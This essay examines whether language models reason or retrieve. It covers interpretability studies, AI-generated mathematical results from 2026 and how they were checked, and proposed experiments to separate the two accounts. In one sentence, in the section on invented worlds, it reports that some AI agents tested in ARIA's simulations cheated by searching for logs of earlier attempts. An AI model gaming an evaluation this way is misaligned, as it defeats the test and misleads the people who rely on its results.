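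The model solves these problems in three stages. Heads in the early layers compare the tokens within each example and mark the last one as an A or a B, largely regardless of which word it is. Heads in the middle layers continue the sequence of As and Bs, as an induction head does with literal tokens. Heads in the late layers then find the word that currently stands for the predicted letter.

To confirm this, the researchers built pairs of prompts in which the same word played the role of A in one and B in the other. Patching the early or middle heads from one prompt into the other pushed the model towards the answer for the other pattern, although the word hadn't changed. Switching off any of the three kinds of head quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while switching off the same number of other heads did little.

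Yang and colleagues call the results "strikingly at odds" with descriptions of language models as approximate retrieval engines. This is a fair objection to the view that models reassemble familiar text, since no text contains these random patterns. It is a weaker objection to the view that models retrieve methods, because completing a pattern could be one of those methods. The variables also aren't perfectly abstract, since the hidden states retain some trace of the particular words. The researchers suggest this may be why the content of a problem affects how well models reason about it.

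Whether a network develops variables seems to depend on how varied its training data is. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on similar patterns. They then changed the hidden state that marked a token as A so that it marked the token as B, and counted how often the model switched to the other pattern's answer. The model never switched with a vocabulary of 50 tokens and nearly always switched with 500 or more.

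In the intermediate case, with 100 tokens and two patterns, the models answered new puzzles correctly but switched only 5% of the time, so they mostly got the right answers without using variables. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised the switching rate to 95%. The researchers also trained models on tokens that always played the same role, then reversed the roles in the test. Models with the small vocabulary failed this test, while those with larger vocabularies passed. Even the small-vocabulary models eventually developed variables if training continued long after their scores had levelled off.

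This contrasts with Hu's addition experiments, in which a larger range of numbers didn't fill the hole, probably because a pattern puzzle only requires a model to register which tokens are the same, while addition depends on the value of each number. Li and Webb also found the same signs of variables in networks without attention, but their models reproduced only the first of Llama's three stages and applied the pattern differently.

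### Can researchers separate recall from reasoning?

If models have both kinds of mechanism, researchers may be able to tell them apart inside the network, or even remove one. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025), Hong and colleagues proposed that a single direction in the hidden state distinguishes the two. A direction is a list of numbers, and its dot product with the hidden state gives a score that should be high when a question calls for reasoning and low when it calls for recall. Other researchers have since used such a direction to guide reinforcement learning.

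In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested the idea on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, with 200 maths problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length. The score from one direction sorted 99.75% of them correctly. In a version of the model that had gone through reinforcement learning, a different single direction sorted 99.5% correctly. The average cosine between the old and new directions was 0.45, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A direction found before reinforcement learning is therefore unreliable afterwards.

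A more basic problem is that the direction may mostly detect the topic, since maths problems and trivia questions use different vocabulary. A program that looked only at the words of the questions sorted 96% of them correctly. A model could give every maths problem a high score and still answer some of them from memory. Nabi didn't intervene on the direction to see whether the model's answers changed.

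Merullo and colleagues intervened on OLMo-2 7B by editing its weights. Their method, like influence functions, relies on how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change. Weights that the model uses for many different texts have moderate curvature on all of them. Weights that it uses to recite one passage strongly affect the loss on that passage but barely affect it on others, so their average curvature is low. The researchers removed the low-curvature weight directions from the feed-forward layers.

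The edited model recited much less of its training text and got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts. It could still answer factual questions when the prompt contained the information, and its logical reasoning was largely unaffected and sometimes improved. These results fit the structure of the circuits well. In the arithmetic circuits, most of the computation happens in the feed-forward layers, where each neuron covers a narrow range of cases, whereas the logic circuit consists mainly of attention heads, which the edit did not change.

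Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic depends on specialised, narrowly used parts of the network, whether or not the model has stored particular sums. Arithmetic may also be more fragile, because a slightly wrong number is a wrong answer. So the edit doesn't prove that arithmetic is memorised, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

### When a patchwork is enough

A critic can accept all of this and still object that a patchwork of heuristics isn't reasoning. Nikankin and colleagues come close to saying so when they point out that heuristics may be enough to predict the legal moves in a board game, but that no heuristic in arithmetic is likely to work for every possible answer.

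But the parts of an algorithm needn't be general on their own, as the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku show. Neither "the sum is between 88 and 97" nor "the sum ends in 5" gives the answer, but if both are true, the sum must be 95, so the last step is a valid deduction. The bag of heuristics offers no such guarantee, because its neurons only add to the scores of candidate answers, and a wrong number can score higher than the right one.

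Hu and colleagues suggest counting a method as rule-based if it needs only a finite set of remembered parts, which a training set of reasonable size can cover. Column addition qualifies because it relies on a small table of digit sums, whereas a method that stores whole sums does not qualify.

Claude's last-digit path passes too, since it uses the same kind of table. Together with the path that estimates the sum's size, it gives a complete method for two-digit sums, but the size estimate is too rough for long ones. For 36 + 59, the estimate can be off by a few units in about 90. For two ten-digit numbers, it would still have to be within a few units, which rough lookups can't do because it requires an accuracy of better than one part in a billion.

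A model can add long numbers by writing out the work column by column, using the same small table for each column. Hu and colleagues trained models to do this by putting a short addition program in the prompt and having the model quote each line as it applied it. After training on sums of up to five digits, Llama 2 7B got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right, compared with less than 40% when it was trained to write the digits without the rules. GPT-3.5 exceeded 95% on twelve-digit sums after only 100 examples.

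The models always chose the right line of the program but sometimes made mistakes in carrying it out, such as deleting two digits from a list instead of one. These mistakes became more common as the numbers grew longer. A solver that has the right rule but applies it imperfectly fails in this way. However, the researchers had supplied the rule, and the same models had failed to learn some entries in the addition table when they had only examples to learn from.

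## Can retrieval explain new results in mathematics?

If nobody has solved a problem, no training text contains the solution. A model's success on an open problem is therefore a more direct test than a renamed puzzle of the strong reading of the retrieval account, which holds that models only reassemble pieces of text. But the test is valid only if the problem was open, and in October 2025 people at OpenAI publicly mistook solved problems for open ones.

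### Ten problems that turned out to be solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on a website. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems from this collection. As eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, which Bloom had listed as open because he didn't know of those papers.

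Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "regurgitated" other people's answers as its own. That seems unfair, because the model had pointed to the papers. It had done a literature search, which is useful but isn't evidence either way about whether it can reason.

A case is harder to classify when a model writes out a proof itself and somebody later finds the same result in print. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind research agent on 700 of Bloom's open problems. Of the 200 candidate solutions they graded, 137 were wrong, 50 were correct but answered a misstated or misread version of the problem, and 13 correctly answered the intended problem.

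| What the team concluded | Problems |
|---|---|
| The model solved the problem, and no earlier solution turned up | 2 |
| The model solved part of the problem, and no earlier solution turned up | 3 |
| The model solved the problem, but a published solution turned up later | 3 |
| The model pointed to a published solution | 5 |

To determine which solutions were new, the team searched the literature, consulted outside experts and read the model's logs for signs that it had taken a solution from a paper. During this work, which took longer than checking the proofs, the number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five. The model could also reproduce a solution it absorbed in pretraining, which would not show up in the logs. Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". One rediscovered solution was to a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test.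 A proof checker can't identify rediscoveries because it tests only whether a proof is correct.

Feng and colleagues suspect that people had already found even the five remaining solutions but not bothered to publish them. An unnoticed earlier solution is much less plausible when a problem is famous and many strong mathematicians have tried it, and less plausible still when most of them expected the opposite answer.

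### Four results from 2026

The unit distance problem meets both conditions. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs. A grid point far from the edge has twelve others at distance 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², and shrinking the grid fivefold turns these into unit distances. Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs grows more slowly than n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero. In May 2026 OpenAI's model disproved this by constructing sets with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many n. According to OpenAI (2026), the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

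Sawin is one of nine mathematicians who checked and shortened the proof. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain how much of it was already known. We can treat the points of a grid as numbers a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Number theorists have long studied richer systems of this kind, called number fields, and knew how to build infinite sequences of them with the properties the proof needs. Some had used such sequences to pack spheres.

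The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix one number field and take more and more points from it. Sawin explains that every choice of field gives Erdős's old bound, so the calculation offers no reason to try a sequence of fields. The model instead limited the size of the numbers and used fields of higher and higher degree, which roughly means more and more dimensions. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had once tried to build a counterexample from number fields. He had thought of increasing the degree, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

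*Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version of the proof written in 14,831 lines of Lean, a proof-checking program. This version assumes only two earlier published results without proof.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns sets of formulas, built from addition and multiplication, that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is never zero, two different inputs that are close enough together can't give the same output. The conjecture was that inputs far apart can't either. These three formulas, which appeared in July 2026, refute it:

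(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is always −2, yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can confirm the shared output with pen and paper. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the whole example with another proof checker, Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The announcement they cite credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's Claude Fable with work that led to the formulas.

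Terence Tao worked through the example in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. For formulas of this size, about 1,300 coefficients have to cancel, while each formula has at most 120 coefficients to adjust, so Tao thinks it highly unlikely that brute force would find the example. The example has a simpler origin in the multiplication of polynomials. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear ones, so it can be split into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, which is why three inputs share an output. The ingredients are old, but Tao has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for the step that makes the example work in exactly three dimensions. People worked out this explanation afterwards, so it doesn't tell us how Fable found the example.

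The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n switches and a list of rules, each naming three switches and a position for each. A rule is satisfied if at least one of its switches is in the named position, and the task is to decide whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying all the settings takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Researchers then used it to argue that many other problems are hard.

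In October 2026 OpenAI's model found a method whose exponent is roughly n times log log n / √(log n). That factor shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any constant c > 0. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that a Lean proof confirms a slightly weaker bound, and that two researchers soon posted simpler proofs. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered.

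The discovery has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method is just an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer. But the discovery is a good test of retrieval, because a model that followed its training text would have treated the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) as true.

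The November result is a fast way to find a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects all the points of a network. The best earlier method without randomness took time proportional to n α(n), where α grows so slowly that it is below 5 for any realistic n. A method that used randomness already ran in linear time, and Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song showed that linear time is possible without it. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers verified the proof themselves and then simplified it. Scott Aaronson, also a complexity theorist, calls the problem "a huge open problem for decades" and adds that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on it.

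These four results rule out the strong reading, at least for these models. The solutions weren't in the training text, and a long proof doesn't pass this kind of checking if its parts only sound right together.

### Old techniques, mostly

The middle reading, on which models can retrieve methods and combine them, is easier to defend. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, even Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says of the unit distance proof that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

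Aaronson describes another November result similarly. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the VP≠VNP conjecture, which says that a certain algebraic expression, the permanent, can't be computed by a short sequence of additions and multiplications. Both proofs seem to involve a difficult compression step followed by diagonalisation, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". Diagonalisation constructs something that differs from every item on a list by making it differ from each item in at least one place. The two companies released their proofs on the same day, which makes a fluke unlikely. The similar techniques are harder to interpret, because two models trained on much the same literature might well retrieve the same combination, but two people who understood the problem might also converge on the same proof.

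At least one result looks less like recombination. In October OpenAI released work on hundreds of open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, wrote that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones that specialists use, and called it "alien craziness". Her messages appeared in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) the day after the release. The proof had a Lean certificate, but she had spent only an evening with it and found it horribly written. Someone may yet recognise familiar parts in it, as happened with the Jacobian example.

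These proofs may all combine known techniques, but so does most human mathematics. William Gasarch, who writes the Computational Complexity blog with Fortnow, suggested in May that the unit distance result might be a rare case in which "the needed math was known". By September he found this restriction odd, because "99% of all theorems" probably use known mathematics (Gasarch, 2026, *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*). If using known methods counts as retrieval, most mathematicians retrieve too, and the word no longer distinguishes models from people who reason.

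A critic might answer that the best human proofs introduce new ideas. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians, was relieved in May that the model had disproved the conjecture, because a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. He thought a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. By August, he had pointed out in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) that models also prove difficult statements. Counterexamples settled only 21% of the problems in OpenAI's October release.

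### Many attempts and a good checker

Kambhampati accepts the unit distance result, but his reply doesn't depend on how original the proofs are. He told Quanta Magazine that a model that only imitates the steps of reasoning can still succeed at "stitching together" a plausible result, which something else can then verify. This would explain why models have improved most in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers during training. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, similarly writes in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that the October release might be a step towards general intelligence or just "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data".

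The number of attempts makes this reply stronger. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and released results on 372. OpenAI says 63% of those 372 are fully solved. If the model stitches proofs together at random and a checker throws out the bad ones, we see only the successes.

But a checker can only reject bad proofs, so something still has to produce a good one. Bubeck says the model didn't use Lean for the unit distance proof, and OpenAI says it hadn't built the system to search through proof strategies. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean certificate. OpenAI hasn't explained its procedure, as Marcus rightly complains, so outsiders can't tell whether Lean also guided the search for those proofs. Using a checker in training helps explain how a model acquired an ability, but it doesn't show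 whether the model reasons or retrieves. People also learn mathematics by having their exercises marked, and we don't conclude that they only retrieve.

An idea from Gowers's remarks on the unit distance proof helps to estimate how much luck could achieve. He proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to find it. If the shortest sufficient set of hints is k bits long, the expert could do without them by trying all 2^k possibilities. With t for the time it takes to work out the proof from the hints, the difficulty is roughly

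2^k + t

Making up for ten bits of missing guidance takes about a thousand attempts, and making up for forty bits takes about a trillion. Leech and colleagues estimate that each October result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. If one serious attempt takes 20,000 tokens, that is enough for at most 1,000 attempts, which make up for about ten bits. Picking the successes out of 4,000 problems accounts for another three or four bits.

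Suppose a hypothetical proof has ten steps, and a solver picks one of 20 known techniques at each step. There are 20^10 combinations, about 10 trillion, so identifying the right one takes about 43 bits of information. Attempts and selection supply at most 14 of those bits, so the model has to supply at least 29 by choosing techniques well. These numbers are rough, but a much larger budget would hardly help, since a thousand times as many attempts would add only ten bits.

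### How to choose the right combination

For the unit distance problem, Gowers's first hint is to look for a counterexample. This hint might take only one bit to write down, but it is worth more than that because nearly everyone believed the conjecture. Sawin suggested a later hint, to try number fields of increasing degree while using primes of limited size. Gowers guesses that the full list of hints would be fairly short, and that a celebrated human proof of a related Erdős conjecture, by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, would need a much longer list.

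Bloom describes the same choices as a series of coincidences. A mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think it worthwhile to generalise the grid to other number fields, and know enough class field theory to finish. Retrieval could supply the class field theory. Trying to disprove the conjecture and generalising the grid were judgements about where to look, and most of the literature suggested looking elsewhere. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, thinks the right group of experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they later spent studying the model's proof, but they had no particular reason to look.

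The model's chain of thought gives some idea of how it chose. Arul Shankar, who also checked the proof, noticed that it spent most of its effort on counterexamples, moving quickly through many ideas until it reached the crucial one, which it worked out methodically. Lean couldn't have identified that idea as worth pursuing, because a proof checker can only assess a finished argument. The model must have had some way of recognising a promising idea, although OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the chain of thought, and even the original may not describe the underlying computation.

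A model may recognise promising ideas by association. Sequences of number fields had already proved useful in geometry, for sphere packing, and one step of the new proof resembles an argument that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used for a different purpose. A model could have chosen these ideas because of their similarity to the problem. Kambhampati would then be right about how it chose its steps. But the result would still be a deduction, as it would be for a theorem prover that picks each valid step by association, and anyone who calls this retrieval would have to accept that chains of known steps can lead to truths nobody knew.

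### Problems the models don't solve

A single spectacular success is little evidence of how often a model succeeds. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems the same 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 per problem, and required proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). These are hard problems that people hadn't solved either, so the low score isn't evidence against reasoning, but it shows how misleading a list of successes can be. Wood makes the same point about the unit distance proof, which doesn't show "all the times AI has claimed to have a proof" and been wrong.

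The proofs also don't show that a model is reliable on easier questions. Strong models have mistaken a plain question about a cowboy for a trick question. A model can make that mistake and still prove a theorem, particularly if it has hours to work on the theorem but only one sentence to answer the cowboy question.

In 2022, Fortnow thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he failed to imagine models finding the proofs themselves within five years. But he still believes that P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, needs new techniques "that AI won't come up with on its own".

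This is a reasonable position for defenders of the middle reading to take, provided that they say in advance what would count as a new technique. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of a "neverending shell game" in which critics pick a new test each time a model passes the last one. If a model settles P versus NP, mathematicians will be able to trace parts of the proof to earlier work, as they can with nearly every proof.

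## Which experiments would tell the two accounts apart?

An experiment can separate the retrieval account from the reasoning account only if the two predict different outcomes and both sides commit to their predictions beforehand. Both sides also need a testable definition of reasoning.

### Defining reasoning for a test

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) sorts correct answers into three kinds. Memorisation reproduces an earlier text almost token for token and survives only small changes of wording. Comprehension relies on learned associations between tokens and survives paraphrase. Reasoning is a search for intermediate concepts that connect the concepts in the question to those in the answer. The solver chooses each step based on the previous ones and decides when to stop, so harder problems can take more steps.

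This definition of reasoning is both too wide and too narrow. It would include someone who looks for a link between salt and sneezing and finds pepper, because it doesn't require each step to follow from the one before. Nwadike and colleagues treat the validity of the steps as a separate measure. But the definition might exclude the deduction about where Russ's spouse was born, because that deduction always takes two steps.

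Nwadike and colleagues' definition of comprehension is more of a problem because it includes grokking, in which a network starts to solve new problems only after very long training. Such a network may have learned a general method, which would fit the reasoning account, so the definition counts some of the disputed cases as association. They also suggest that a model that has seen three school maths problems may have to reason about the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 can complete a familiar pattern. That can happen, but a model could also keep using a general method after many examples, just as someone who has added 10,000 pairs of numbers still adds the next pair.

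### Predictions that can differ

The table compares the reasoning account with two versions of the retrieval account. In the strong version, models only reassemble text, while in the middle version they retrieve and combine methods.

| | Strong reading | Middle reading | Reasoning account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples needed | Grow with the number of whole problems | Grow with the number of different steps | Grow with the number of underlying rules |
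| Errors on longer problems | Most new problems fail, even short ones | Errors jump soon after the longest training length | Errors per step stay about the same |
| One premise changes midway | The familiar answer stays | The answer follows if the next steps are familiar | The answer follows even from a strange premise |
| Nearest training examples removed | The model fails there | It succeeds if other examples contain every step | It succeeds if the other examples still make the rule clear |
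| Method learned in one subject | Stays in that subject | Carries over to similar subjects | Carries over wherever the structure is the same |

The strong reading fails if the outcome in any row matches either of the other two columns. The middle reading is harder to refute, because a retrieved method can contain variables, as Chollet's vector programs do. A model with such a method might need few examples and respond correctly to a changed premise. The strongest evidence against the middle reading would be a steady error rate on inputs far longer than those in training, and the use of a method in a subject that no training text had connected with it.

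None of these outcomes would refute the weak reading, on which models do best on familiar kinds of task. Other outcomes would count against the reasoning account. If errors jump just past the lengths seen in training, or the model fails wherever it lacks close examples, it hasn't learned a general procedure for the task.

### When experimenters know the whole corpus

Experimenters who write all the training text themselves know exactly what a model has seen. In the two-hop experiments on small transformers, this let them establish that no text joined the two facts. The same control is possible with data other than text. The economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of simulated planets that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about orbits, but according to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in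 a Chinese science newspaper, it came up with a different wrong law for each planetary system instead of the one law that governed them all.

Few researchers can afford to train a large model this way. The rest can use an open model whose developers publish its training text, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models. They can then search that text for the test question, its answer, or any document that mentions both facts the question combines. A search can prove that such a text was there, but it can easily miss a paraphrase or a translation. Influence functions don't need matching words, but they also miss relevant passages. A more reliable design adds invented material to an open model's training data, so that experimenters know everything the data contains about that material.

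### Hassabis's 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The model has to learn from old text alone because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes, telling a current model to forget later knowledge doesn't reliably remove it.

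Several groups had built models of this kind by 2026. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared their own, TypewriterLM, with others in *A Language Model from 1913*. They asked the conversational versions about events before each model's cutoff, and gave the base versions an easy multiple-choice school science test, on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Earlier events recalled | School science |
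|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 5.6% | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 6.2% | 43.3% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | not tested | 77.4% |

Models this weak are unlikely to discover relativity. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried to get one trained on text from before 1900 to do so. Hla described observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator. The model once proposed that light breaks up into separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed and imitated the phrasing of old physics books.

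Even the pulses may reflect ideas already in the training data. The published description of *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the basis for the physics models, lists further training on physics texts from before 1905, and Max Planck had introduced energy quanta in 1900. Hla also released a stricter version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, whose description says that the standard base model included some later data.

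Information from after the cutoff has leaked into other models too. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report in *Introducing talkie* that their model can give facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany, despite a cutoff at the end of 1930. TypewriterLM had information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act because some journals in the collection were dated by the year they began. Luo and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of later events leaked, but this is only mildly reassuring because the models also recall so few earlier events.

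Levine and colleagues used a better control than most. They trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from the web. The twin did better on standard tests than the model trained on old text, and about half of its lead disappeared when they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. Poor scans of the old text may explain some of the rest. In a separate experiment, models trained on raw machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions.

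Levine and colleagues also asked such models to write programs in Python, a language invented about 60 years after the models' training cutoff. The models saw a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each problem. Every correct answer was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best one, the model saw a function that shifts letters five places forward and wrote its inverse by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The model can't have recalled the answer from Python code in its training data, but in 100 attempts it could also have copied the example and changed the right character by luck.

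A model that passed the 1911 test would refute the strong reading. The middle reading could still hold, because Einstein had published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in 1907, and the mathematics of curved spaces was older still. A failure would show much less. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that Einstein needed abduction, which means inventing a hypothesis to explain the observations, and that nobody could have deduced the axioms of general relativity from earlier knowledge. Zahavy accepts that a current model could plausibly do the deduction if given Einstein's assumptions. A fairer test of deduction would therefore give an old model the premises of a later result and ask what follows.

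Invented worlds avoid the problem of dates. Britain's research agency ARIA (2026) tests AI agents in simulations with hidden rules that the agents have to discover by experiment. However, some agents cheated in early runs by looking for the logs of previous attempts.

### Changing a single step

Researchers can change one intermediate result, either in the written text or by patching a hidden state, and see what happens to the answer. Nwadike and colleagues recommend a test of this kind for written steps. The test shows that the model uses the intermediate result only if the answer changes to the one that follows from the new result, because damaging the computation can also change the answer. For instance, when researchers swapped the computations above a row of dots between two problems, most of the DeepSeek V3 answers that changed did not become the other problem's answer.

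The new premise should also be unfamiliar. Researchers have replaced Texas with California inside a model, but the model had already stored both states' capitals. In a stronger test, experimenters would insert a state they had invented, with its capital given in the prompt. They should also change an irrelevant detail to check that the answer stays the same.

### What can spoil the comparison

Test questions leak into training text. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and found 13.8% of them online alongside the right answer. They also hid one wrong option in each question and asked six models to restore it. Five reproduced it word for word 13–21% of the time, which is hard to do without having seen the question, although some options are easy to guess. Accuracy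 also fell by an average of seven percentage points when the researchers replaced names in the questions with indirect descriptions, but these descriptions add a step, so the drop doesn't measure memorisation alone.

New questions solve only part of the problem. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish leaked test items from task contamination, in which a model has practised on many problems of the same type. A model won't have seen a newly written equation, but it may have practised on many similar ones.

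A model may also recognise a disguised problem. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms of their field, but a model that sees through the disguise could recall the discovery. Asking the model what the puzzle reminds it of isn't a reliable check. A better test changes the problem's structure so that the remembered answer is wrong, as in the riddles whose trick had been removed. A model that gives the remembered answer then makes a particular error that experimenters can count.

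A model can use more computing time on one version of a problem than on another, as when unfamiliar names make it write more and reach its token limit. Experimenters should report accuracy at several token limits and count the attempts that were cut off.

An experiment that alters problems needs human participants to show whether the altered versions are simply harder. People should get the same instructions and examples as the model, and pencil and paper if the model can write a chain of thought. The wording also has to suit the solver. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of common sense in old-fashioned prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%.

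Small models are a poor substitute for large ones, because a mechanism may appear only with more parameters or more varied training. Experimenters can train several sizes and look for a trend, but even a clear trend may not continue at larger sizes.

### One experiment from start to finish

Suppose experimenters invent a game with rows of four beads, each in one of 20 colours. The four operations are swapping the first two beads, swapping the middle two, moving the first bead to the end, and reversing the row. Each operation has a made-up name. A problem consists of a row and a list of operations, and the solver has to give the final row. The training problems have at most six operations, and their solutions show the row after each operation.

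The game allows 20^4 = 160,000 rows. A model could store 640,000 steps, one for each combination of row and operation, or learn four rules. There are about 655 million whole problems with six operations. The experimenters find how many training examples a model needs to solve 90% of new problems, then repeat the training with more colours or longer problems.

| What the model learns | Twice as many colours | One more operation |
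|---|---|---|
| Whole problems | 16 times as much to learn | 4 times as much |
| Steps for particular rows | 16 times as much | No change |
| Rules that work for any colour | At most twice as much | No change |

Next, they remove every training problem in which the solver has to swap the first two beads and the first bead is one of five chosen colours. Those colours still appear everywhere else. A model that has learned to swap the beads whatever their colour should solve the missing cases, but one that has learned a separate link for each colour shouldn't.

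To test the effect of problem length, the experimenters measure the model's error rate per step on problems with up to six operations and use it to forecast the score on longer ones. A model that gets 1% of steps wrong and never corrects itself should solve 94% of problems with six operations and 79% of those with 24. The reasoning account predicts a score near that forecast. Defenders of the middle reading should predict a much lower score and specify the length at which they expect the drop.

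They also replace the written row halfway through some problems, and count an answer as correct only if it follows from the replacement. Finally, they apply the same operations to guests in a row of seats, with one example of each operation in the prompt. No training text has used the operations on people.

The experiment needs several controls. For one model, the experimenters remove the same number of training problems at random. Another model learns a version of the game in which each operation turns each row into an arbitrary other row, so there is no rule to find and the model has to store every step. If this model gets a removed step right more often than chance allows, information about the removed steps has leaked. The experimenters train small models of several sizes from scratch and add the game to the training of an open model with a searchable corpus. All the models have the same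 token limits. Volunteers learn the game from the same kind of examples and can write down each row.

The strong reading predicts that the number of examples needed will quadruple with each added operation, and that models will fail with the guests. The middle reading predicts that models will solve new short problems, but that their errors will increase sharply on problems with more than six operations. The reasoning account predicts that models will also handle the missing colours, the longer problems and the guests.

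A mixed result could also be informative. If a model handles the missing colours and the guests but fails at eight operations, it has learned rules with variables but not how to apply them repeatedly, which fits the middle reading. If it succeeds at 24 operations but fails on the missing colours, it has learned a general way to chain steps but has stored the steps themselves case by case, like someone who knows column addition but not all the digit sums.

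The open model might also pass every test while the models trained from scratch fail. That would mean its earlier training supplied something useful, perhaps computer code that reorders lists. Finding such code in the corpus would show where the model could have learned the method, but the model would still be applying it to beads and guests that no text had described. If most of the volunteers also fail the test with the guests, a model's failure on that test is weak evidence about whether it reasons.
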